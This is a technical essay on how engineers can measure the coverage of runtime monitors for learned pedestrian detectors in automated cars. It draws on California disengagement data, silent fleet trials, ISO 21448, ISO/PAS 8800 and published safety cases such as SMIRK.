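Drivers often take over when nothing is wrong. Khan and colleagues note that companies told their test drivers to disengage if they had any doubts. A driver may also act just before the car would have raised an alarm in time, and the disengagement then counts as the driver's in the report. Both effects make the car's share of disengagements too low as an estimate of coverage. But failures that neither the car nor the driver noticed are missing from the reports, which makes the share too high.

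Car-initiated disengagements are also of several kinds. An analysis of the 2021 reports, summarised by Khan and colleagues, attributed 69 per cent of all disengagements to functional insufficiencies and 14 per cent to faults in software, hardware or other parts of the system. In another 8 per cent, the car had correctly handed over control without any hazard. If a monitor applies the brakes but leaves automated driving on, the reports might not record the intervention.

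Companies also used different rules for which takeovers to report. Waymo simulated what would have happened without the driver's intervention and left out cases where nothing bad would have followed. Suppose a car disengages 20 times by itself and its driver takes over 80 times, but only 10 of those takeovers prevented something dangerous. The car initiated 20 per cent of all disengagements, but if the company leaves out the other 70 takeovers, that share rises to 20/30, or 67 per cent, for the same car and driver. If only 5 of the car's own disengagements followed a dangerous failure, the car detected 5 of the 15 known dangerous failures, or 33 per cent.

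The statewide figures mostly reflect a few companies. Apple submitted 73 per cent of the reports in 2022 and 49 per cent in 2023. The car's share statewide rose from 11 to 17 per cent, but this could have happened without any car getting better at detecting its failures. If the car's share had been 5 per cent at Apple and 28 per cent elsewhere in both years, the drop in Apple's proportion of the reports would have produced the same rise.

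The written explanations also do little to separate dangerous failures from harmless ones. The 8,216 reports for 2022 contain only 238 different descriptions. The reported causes changed quickly too. Planning problems fell from 30 per cent of reports in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023, while wrong predictions of what other road users would do rose from 19 to 30 per cent. Khan and colleagues attribute such changes partly to companies joining or leaving the programme and to different ways of describing the same facts. The failures themselves may also have changed, in which case a coverage figure from 2022 would have been out of date a year later.

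Even so, the reports are enough to test a claim of very high coverage. Suppose all 937 disengagements that the cars initiated in 2022 were correct responses to dangerous failures. Coverage across all the cars could then have reached 99 per cent only if at most 9 of the 7,279 driver takeovers followed a dangerous failure that the car would have missed. If 1 per cent of the takeovers did, coverage was at most 93 per cent, and if 10 per cent did, it was at most 56 per cent. A company that claims 99 per cent would therefore have to show that nearly all its drivers' interventions were unnecessary or came before the car would have detected the failure itself.

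A company can check this with its own logs. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), such logs could identify the underlying causes of failures, which the public data do not. As an example of the analysis, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists every actual contact with another road user or object over 6.1 million miles, along with the cases where a simulation predicted a contact if the driver had not disengaged the system. An engineer could replay these cases to the monitor and count its alarms. The result would still depend on the simulation's assumptions about how other people would have reacted.

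*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an earlier finding that automatic disengagements became rarer with experience while manual ones remained frequent, and attributes the difference to people's continuing lack of trust. But the same pattern would appear if developers had mostly fixed the failures that their cars could already recognise. Coverage would then have fallen, as it did in Terrosi and colleagues' simulations. The public reports are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

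### California's new measure

California has replaced disengagement reports. The California DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included precautionary and routine interventions. That description differs from the text of the old regulation, which limited reports to detected failures and takeovers required for safety.

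The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026, with monthly reports due to begin on 26 August, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). During tests with a driver, companies now report takeovers prompted by a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from driving reliably, including when its performance is "degraded or inhibited".

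This may be a better measure of reliability, but it is less useful for estimating coverage. The form, California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, covers the time, place and causes of a failure but not who noticed it first. It is also unclear whether a company would report a detector that misses a person in a long hooded coat. The detector's performance is inadequate, but the company might decide that nothing has malfunctioned because the detector is working exactly as trained.

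Companies must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. These reports could reveal some interventions by a monitor, but they would not include an emergency stop for a pedestrian on a 25 mph street.

### Running a monitor silently

A developer can collect better evidence by running a new monitor silently in a fleet. The monitor receives live data and logs its alarms but is not connected to the brakes, so false alarms do no harm and the monitor can't change the situation it is evaluating. The developer can also compare several alarm thresholds on the same journeys.

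The log of alarms shows how many were warranted but doesn't include the failures the monitor missed. To estimate how many it missed, people have to review randomly chosen periods of driving in which it raised no alarm. The cars therefore have to save some of the driving without alarms as well as the seconds around each alarm. If the developer samples only situations in which the detector found a pedestrian, the sample will leave out people it never found.

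Suppose the developer divides the driving into ten-second clips, and the detector fails dangerously in 100 of every million. As in the first example of false alarms, the monitor catches 90 of these failures and also raises about 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers can check all the flagged clips and confirm the 90 failures. The other 10 failures are among the about 990,000 clips that the monitor didn't flag.

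If reviewers watch n randomly chosen unflagged clips and find no failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the share with a failure is below about 3/n. Multiplying this by 990,000 gives the largest plausible number of misses, which sets a lower limit on coverage:

| Unflagged clips reviewed, no failure found | Largest plausible number of misses per million clips | Coverage at least | Viewing time |
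| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 297 | 23% | 28 hours |
| 130,000 | 23 | 80% | 361 hours |
| 300,000 | 10 | 90% | 833 hours |
| 3.3 million | 0.9 | 99% | 9,167 hours |

Even if reviewers find no miss in 10,000 clips, as in the first row, the monitor may catch fewer than a quarter of the dangerous failures. With the monitor in the example, reviewers would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no miss in a sample that size. They would probably find at least one in 130,000 clips, and a single miss would lower the guaranteed coverage from 80 to about 71 per cent. These limits also assume that the count of 90 confirmed failures is exact and that the reviewers overlook nothing.

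A developer can find misses faster by using hindsight. If a pedestrian appears in the detector's output only when she is five metres away, a program can trace her backwards through the recording and flag the earlier images in which the detector missed her. A slower, more accurate network can also search the recordings overnight. Both methods help improve the monitor, but like capture-recapture, they cannot account for a person whom every network misses throughout, so the random sample is still necessary.

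Developers can reduce the work with importance sampling, by reviewing a larger share of the clips with alarm scores just below the threshold. If they review one in ten of those clips and one in a thousand of the rest, each miss counts as 10 in the first group and 1,000 in the second. A single unexpected miss in the second group could therefore make up most of the estimate.

Silent operation does not show whether braking would have prevented a collision. If people are driving the cars, the mix of failures may also differ from that in automated driving, because a person may slow down or change lanes before the detector's mistake becomes dangerous.

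### Safety performance indicators

Once a monitor is in service, engineers can look for signs that its assumed coverage was wrong. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators for this purpose. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the engineers have to reconsider the claim, even if nobody has been hurt. (ISO 21448 also requires monitoring in the field.)

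Suppose the monitor's claimed coverage in the safety case is 90 per cent and the fleet has about 100 dangerous failures a month. If the claim is true, the engineers should expect the monitor to miss about 10 of them. To allow for chance variation, they might set the threshold at 16 misses, which a monitor with 90 per cent coverage would reach in about 5 per cent of months. If true coverage is only 80 per cent, they should expect about 20 misses, and the monthly count has an 84 per cent chance of reaching the threshold.

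This assumes that the engineers discover every miss. If they discover only one in ten, they should expect to record one miss a month at 90 per cent coverage and two at 80 per cent. A threshold of four would rarely cause a false alarm, but the indicator would reach it in only 14 per cent of months at the lower coverage. The engineers would then take seven months on average to learn that the monitor misses twice as many failures as claimed. An indicator that stays below its threshold is therefore weak evidence of the claimed coverage unless the engineers also know what fraction of misses they discover.

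The engineers also have to track the number of failures. If failures doubled to 200 a month and coverage stayed at 90 per cent, the monitor would miss 20 a month instead of 10. The indicator would correctly show greater danger, but the coverage claim would still be true.

Engineers can use other indicators to test an assumption behind the coverage figure without waiting for misses. In the earlier simulation example, coverage was 69 per cent if foggy nights made up 1 per cent of driving and 54 per cent if they made up 3 per cent. Engineers can measure within weeks how often a fleet drives on foggy nights. If the share is closer to 3 per cent, they know that the 69 per cent estimate was too high. This works only for conditions they have already identified as important.

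### Interviews with engineers

To choose such conditions and thresholds, engineers need some idea of how the learned component fails. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners about this kind of work, for 60 to 90 minutes each. The interviewees included developers, a requirements engineer, a functional safety manager and two academic researchers with industry experience. The five companies worked on telecommunications, cars, automated driving, industrial cameras and software for connected devices.

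The researchers identified 17 challenges, including the lack of failure models for learned components. Engineers can break ordinary software into parts and trace how a fault in one part causes the whole to fail. But four interviewees said they could see only a model's inputs and outputs. One said that after an error, the team could not tell whether classification, planning or execution was responsible.

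Commercial secrecy was part of the problem. The same interviewee said about the model's inner workings, "That's because we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us". A car maker without access to a network's internal values cannot use a monitor like Outside-the-Box, which checks them. Heyn and colleagues recommend avoiding restrictive protection of intellectual property. This would give engineers more ways to monitor a model, but even full access would probably not give them a complete failure model.

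Five interviewees had difficulty defining the conditions a monitor should check. They could obtain a confidence score, for example, but did not know how it related to correct behaviour. Heyn and colleagues recommend relating such scores to measured performance before using them in a monitor. Doing so requires the same labelled failures as a coverage estimate.

Five interviewees said that the safety standards their companies used lacked suitable guidance for developing learned models. One contrasted ISO 26262's failure rates for hardware with its process-based approach to software. Another objected to making the monitor solely responsible for safety, because "it should be the combination of the two that makes up safety". Interviewees also mentioned the limited computing power in cars and the correct detections lost when the model's output has to pass a second check.

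Ten interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, especially because the companies suggested whom to interview. Most of the published remarks about black boxes come from one interview. The researchers did take care to limit their own bias. Two of them attended each interview, and two who had not done the first round of analysis did the second. Thirteen researchers also reviewed the preliminary themes in a workshop, although three of them had been interviewees. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that experienced teams have had to specify monitors without a failure model, but it does not show how many have, or whether any measured their monitors' coverage.

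## What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 accept as evidence of monitor effectiveness

Several engineers interviewed by Heyn and colleagues said their safety standards gave little guidance on learned models. For road vehicles, two ISO documents address the errors such models make. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance specific to AI. Under both, developers are expected to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they can largely choose what evidence to use.

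### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For the pedestrian detector, the four areas might include these scenarios:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1: the detector finds a person in summer clothes by day | Area 2: the detector misses a person in a long hooded coat, as earlier tests showed |
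| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has tested the detector on people with umbrellas, but it finds them | Area 3: the detector misses wheelchair users, and nobody has noticed |

Developers aim to shrink areas 2 and 3. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) outlines how they do this. They analyse the risk of each hazard and look for the conditions that trigger it. If the car's response to those conditions is unacceptable, they modify the function and repeat the analysis. They then test the known hazardous scenarios during verification and search for unknown ones during validation. Finally, they estimate how likely the car is to meet hazardous scenarios that they still haven't found.

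Adding a monitor is one way to modify the function. In area 2, developers can test the monitor directly, for example by having people in hooded coats step in front of the car on a test track. In area 3, they have no list of scenarios to test, so they need a sample of ordinary driving. They also have to repeat the risk analysis with the monitor included, because a monitor that brakes unnecessarily creates new hazardous scenarios.

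ISO 21448 distinguishes an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is reasonable, from a validation target, which is a value that developers use to argue that they have met the criterion. Suppose the criterion is at most one undetected dangerous failure per million kilometres. Driving three million kilometres without such a failure would demonstrate this with 95 per cent confidence, so that distance could be the validation target.

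This target applies to the detector and monitor together, and developers could meet it without calculating the monitor's coverage. If they know the detector has 100 dangerous failures per million kilometres, they can work out that the monitor must catch 99 per cent of them. But demonstrating 99 per cent requires the monitor to catch 299 failures in a row, which takes about three million kilometres of driving, so testing the monitor separately doesn't reduce the distance they must drive.

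*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) examines how developers can combine several kinds of evidence to argue that they have met such a criterion. They still have to find out how often the monitor fails, whatever evidence they use.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. It extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It covers AI that performs a vehicle function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, including learned monitors.

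*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists many of the requirements in ISO/PAS 8800. For random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults", developers must follow ISO 26262. For example, they can use its coverage tables for the lockstep cores that run a pedestrian detector, and they treat a cropping bug in the detector's night mode as an ordinary software fault. For errors of the AI itself, developers must define sufficient measures to reduce the risk, and the effectiveness of the chosen combination "shall be supported by an argument". The combination can include better training as well as a monitor, so this wording does not require a separate figure for the monitor's effectiveness.

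Neither Hawkins's list nor the specification's introduction sets a detection rate for monitors. ISO explains that it could not give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because applications vary widely and the technology is changing quickly. The specification instead sets out principles for an argument specific to each project. It doesn't exclude numbers, since it has a subclause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. An annex contains an example argument, which in ISO's August 2024 draft includes "assurance claim points", where developers give additional support for an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence.

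Developers of monitors already cite ISO/PAS 8800. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents a monitor called FAME as a verifiable safety mechanism under ISO 26262. According to the paper, FAME also supports ISO/PAS 8800 by linking safety goals to formal specifications, the monitor's decisions and audit logs. An auditor can use these links to check what the monitor was meant to detect and what it did, but they do not show how many dangerous failures satisfy the formal specification and therefore cause no alarm.

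### Hawkins's stop-sign example

Hawkins applies the specification to a car that recognises traffic signs with a camera. The analysis starts from the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. The developers then consider how many signs it will meet, how many images it will take of each one and how far away it must start to brake. This leads to three requirements:

- The network must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95 per cent of images taken within 80 metres of it.
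- When there is no stop sign, the network must report none in more than 99 per cent of images.
- The detected position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

A network could meet the first requirement and still miss some signs in every image. At 50 km/h and 30 images per second, the car takes about 170 images of a sign over the last 80 metres, so it would have plenty of chances to recognise each sign if the misses were scattered. But the network would also meet the requirement if it recognised 95 out of 100 signs in every image taken of them and never recognised the other five. A car that passed 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles would then miss ten of them. Hawkins notes that the system architect can specify how many images must contain a detection, but the 95 per cent figure does not guarantee that every sign reaches that number.

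The developers next combine the three requirements into a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. They have about 52,000 images from German roads, but the car is meant for Britain, so they remove the signs that don't apply in Britain. They also create artificial rain, fog and glare. The network they choose keeps the required score up to a haze level of 0.5. If testing shows this is not enough, Hawkins suggests the developers might restrict the system to a certain level of fog.

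A monitor placed before the network can reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that show camera damage, and trigger a safe state. Developers can then assume that the images reaching the network have certain qualities. Hawkins sets no detection rate for this monitor, and a restriction on fog would also require a way to recognise fog.

Suppose the car meets 10,000 stop signs, 500 of them in fog beyond the limit. The network misses 5 per cent of signs in the permitted conditions and 60 per cent in the dense fog:

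| Share of dense fog that the monitor recognises | Signs missed in permitted conditions | Signs missed in dense fog | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 475 | 0 | 475 |
| 90% | 475 | 30 | 505 |
| 50% | 475 | 150 | 625 |

An argument based only on tests in permitted conditions would predict 475 missed signs regardless of what the monitor did. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) addresses this kind of gap. It observes that existing arguments for quantitative targets rely mainly on statistical testing, and proposes an equation that also includes evidence about operation. The paper presents this partly as a way to help developers who might be unable to justify an innovative system from test results alone. In the stop-sign example, the additional evidence would make the system look worse than the tests do.

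### The SMIRK safety case

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator, and published its software and safety case. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 items of safety evidence for a learned component. They restricted the operational design domain to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.

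SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object and the software calculates the time to collision.
2. If this is less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If the network reports one, an autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training images.
4. A set of rules checks whether the detection is physically plausible. (Pedestrians do not fly, for example.)
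5. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes.

The autoencoder runs only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so it can prevent unnecessary braking but cannot detect a pedestrian the network missed. This design follows from the project's hazard analysis, because a driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but cannot counteract sudden, unnecessary braking. The reasoning is sound for a driver-assistance system but would not hold for a car without an attentive driver.

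False alarms are also dangerous in this design. When SMIRK's monitor wrongly rejects an image, it stops the car from braking for a real person, and an object it has rejected once stays rejected. If the network recognises 98 of 100 pedestrians and the monitor rejects three of those 98, the complete system misses five people instead of two. An engineer therefore has to measure the monitor's effect on both unnecessary braking, which it reduces, and missed pedestrians, which it can increase.

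Borg and colleagues set detailed requirements for pedestrian recognition:

| Property | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy within 80 metres | 93% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% |
| False detections within 80 metres | At most one per 1,000 images |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss | At most 1% |
| Error in the pedestrian's position | At most 50 centimetres |
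| Speed | At least 10 images per second |

The limit on false detections is less strict than it appears. At ten images per second, the network examines 40 images in the four seconds before a collision. If false detections were independent between images, the network would mistake about 4 per cent of other objects for a pedestrian at least once.

The monitor only has to reject false detections on input that doesn't resemble the training data, with no minimum rate. The developers chose the network's own confidence threshold to meet the limit of one false detection per 1,000 images on their validation data, so meeting that limit is not evidence that the monitor works.

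They set the monitor's threshold so that it rejected about as many validation images as there were unusual ones. Matching these counts does not ensure that the rejected images are the unusual ones. If 100 images are unusual and the monitor rejects 100, it may have caught 90 of them and wrongly rejected 10 normal images, or caught 50 and wrongly rejected 50.

In testing, the autoencoder's results were highly unreliable for close-up images, so Borg and colleagues switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. At speeds below 9 km/h, a stationary object four seconds ahead is inside that distance, so the monitor never checks it.

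Borg and colleagues tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations, and 13 with a simple shape such as a cone or a cube, chosen from 324. They also created a second version of each scenario with small random changes. Even if the car ignored the object in all 26 runs with a shape, and those runs were a random sample, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it ignores such objects at least 89 per cent of the time. The runs would also provide little evidence about the monitor if the network never mistook a shape for a person, because the monitor would have had no errors to detect.

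Counting the network's errors was difficult too. Borg and colleagues counted a box as a false detection if its intersection over union with the true box was below 0.5. Two boxes that scored 0.3 and 0.4 counted as false even though they were around a real pedestrian and braking would have been right. They conclude that tests of single images cannot replace tests of the whole system. Object detection also has no countable "correct non-detections", so they report false detections per image. A false alarm rate for an object detector therefore needs a denominator such as images, hours or kilometres.

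The main limitation Borg and colleagues state is that using simulated data particularly weakens the validity of the negative examples, which are the unusual inputs. They generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians but only 100 with other objects, all of them spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids or cylinders. A monitor that rejects a cube may still accept a deer or a picture of a man on a billboard. The pedestrians were not very diverse either, since every child in the simulator's catalogue was a boy and every road worker was a man.

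Borg and colleagues consider the evidence sufficient for SMIRK's narrow domain. Their openness makes the safety case unusually useful, because anyone can see which claims are supported by numbers. The safety case also shares a limit of AMLAS, which focuses mainly on development and does not fully address systems that keep learning in operation, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025).

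### Arguments about monitors in the Adelard templates

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for the safety consultancy Adelard, includes a template for arguing specifically for a monitor. They divide a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. The monitor template has three main claims: the learned sensor has the required property, the monitor's guards detect when the system is about to leave its permitted region, and the recovery action brings it back.

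The template also includes a "side claim" that these three parts work in combination, and Bloomfield and colleagues regard the reasoning behind this claim as the important part of the template. Suppose the guard of a braking system detects every failure within one second, and the brakes always stop the car within 1.5 seconds. Even if both claims are true, detection and braking together can take 2.5 seconds, so the car could hit a pedestrian who is only two seconds away.

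The guards can check the environment, the learned component's internal state or its behaviour. Unlike SMIRK's developers, Bloomfield and colleagues avoid machine learning in the guards, because it might make their behaviour impossible to verify. They also point out that a small change in an image can cause a large change in a network's output, which a guard that checks for a permitted range of outputs will miss if both outputs are within the range.

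They ask developers to record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. Their examples include a guard that takes too long, a guard that intervenes so often that it creates danger, and a guard that is prone to fail in the same situations as the sensor. A guard can also become outdated when the sensor changes. Developers can answer a defeater with more evidence, a simpler design or a narrower claim. Any defeaters they cannot answer stay documented in the safety case.

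The templates include examples of numerical claims, which Bloomfield and colleagues call rather speculative. One is that adding a GPS guard reduces false detections of traffic lights by 80 per cent, which is close to a coverage figure for one kind of failure. Another is that a system correctly identifies 95 per cent of the traffic lights in the city of Vitoria "with confidence 60%". Testing 18 lights without a miss would support that claim, but 95 per cent confidence would require 59.

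In a third example, two cameras each miss 15 per cent of vehicles, and the claim is that only 2 per cent are missed by both. That figure is the product of the two rates, so it holds only if the cameras fail independently. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for evidence of independence but accept that a limit on the dependence is more realistic.

### Can an argument hide a missing number?

In the monitor template, Bloomfield and colleagues treat confidence "qualitatively and informally". A developer could therefore claim that a guard "adequately detects missed pedestrians" and support this with a design review, a list of completed tests and an analysis showing that the guard uses a different sensor. Even if all of this evidence were sound, a reader wouldn't know whether the guard catches 99 of 100 failures or 60. Both worked examples above have this gap because Hawkins and Borg and colleagues set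 numerical requirements for the network but not for the monitor.

Defenders of structured arguments can reply that a number may be just as misleading. Coverage depends on the mix of failures, so a single rate prescribed by ISO would be wrong for most cars. Borg and colleagues cite earlier researchers who stress that accuracy figures alone cannot determine whether a system is safe. A monitor with a high detection rate may also raise constant false alarms. Claims without evidence are also easier to find in a structured argument than in a long test report.

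These are good reasons for ISO not to set a universal detection rate, but they don't excuse a developer from reporting the rate for a particular car. The developer can specify that car's conditions of use and measure the monitor's detection rate under them. Until then, the safety case could include this defeater: "Nobody has measured how many missed pedestrians the monitor fails to detect." An assessor could then decide whether the remaining evidence is strong enough.

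### A claim for the pedestrian monitor

For the car with the forward camera, suppose the monitor uses lidar and the developers have run it silently for three million kilometres. A claim that includes the missing number could look like this:

| Part of the claim | Wording | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure population | The detector returns no usable box for a person in the car's path, on city streets with a 50 km/h limit and no snow | 300 failures that people found by reviewing the driving without using the monitor's alarms |
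| Detection | The monitor detects at least 92% of these failures in time, with 95% confidence | Timely alarms in 285 of the 300 failures |
| Time margin | An alarm counts only if it comes at least 0.2 seconds before the last moment at which braking can prevent the collision | Recorded alarm times and braking tests |
| False alarms | The monitor brakes unnecessarily at most once per 10,000 km, with 95% confidence | 270 false alarms in three million kilometres |
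| Independence | The monitor shares no sensor, processor or training data with the detector | Design analysis and the causes of the 15 misses |
| Changes that void the claim | Retraining, a new alarm threshold, different sensors or use outside the stated conditions | Version records and field data |

The population comes first because the other figures mean little without it. Bensalem and colleagues suggest a two-level statistical guarantee, which also applies here. The first level concerns the monitor's confidence in classifying an input as safe or not, and the second concerns the probability that a future input is one it can classify confidently. The developers should likewise report what share of the car's driving falls within the stated conditions. If that share is 97 per cent, the claim provides no evidence about the other 3 per cent.

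At 50 km/h, the time margin requires an alarm while the pedestrian is at least 15 metres ahead. The developers measured the detection figure on the detector's own failures, so it doesn't rely on multiplying failure rates. If lorry spray hides a pedestrian from both sensors, that failure stays in the sample and counts as a miss. The separate analysis of independence is still useful because it can reveal shared causes that happened not to occur in the 300 failures.

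This evidence would be expensive. At an average speed of 40 km/h, people would have to review 75,000 hours of driving.

The claim would also show that this car does not meet the earlier acceptance criterion of one undetected failure per million kilometres. The detector fails 100 times over that distance, and a monitor with 92 per cent coverage misses eight of those failures. If retraining reduced the detector's failures to 12 per million kilometres and coverage stayed the same, the car would just meet the criterion. But the coverage figure would no longer be valid after retraining. To measure coverage again on another 300 failures, the developers would have to drive 25 million kilometres at the new failure rate.
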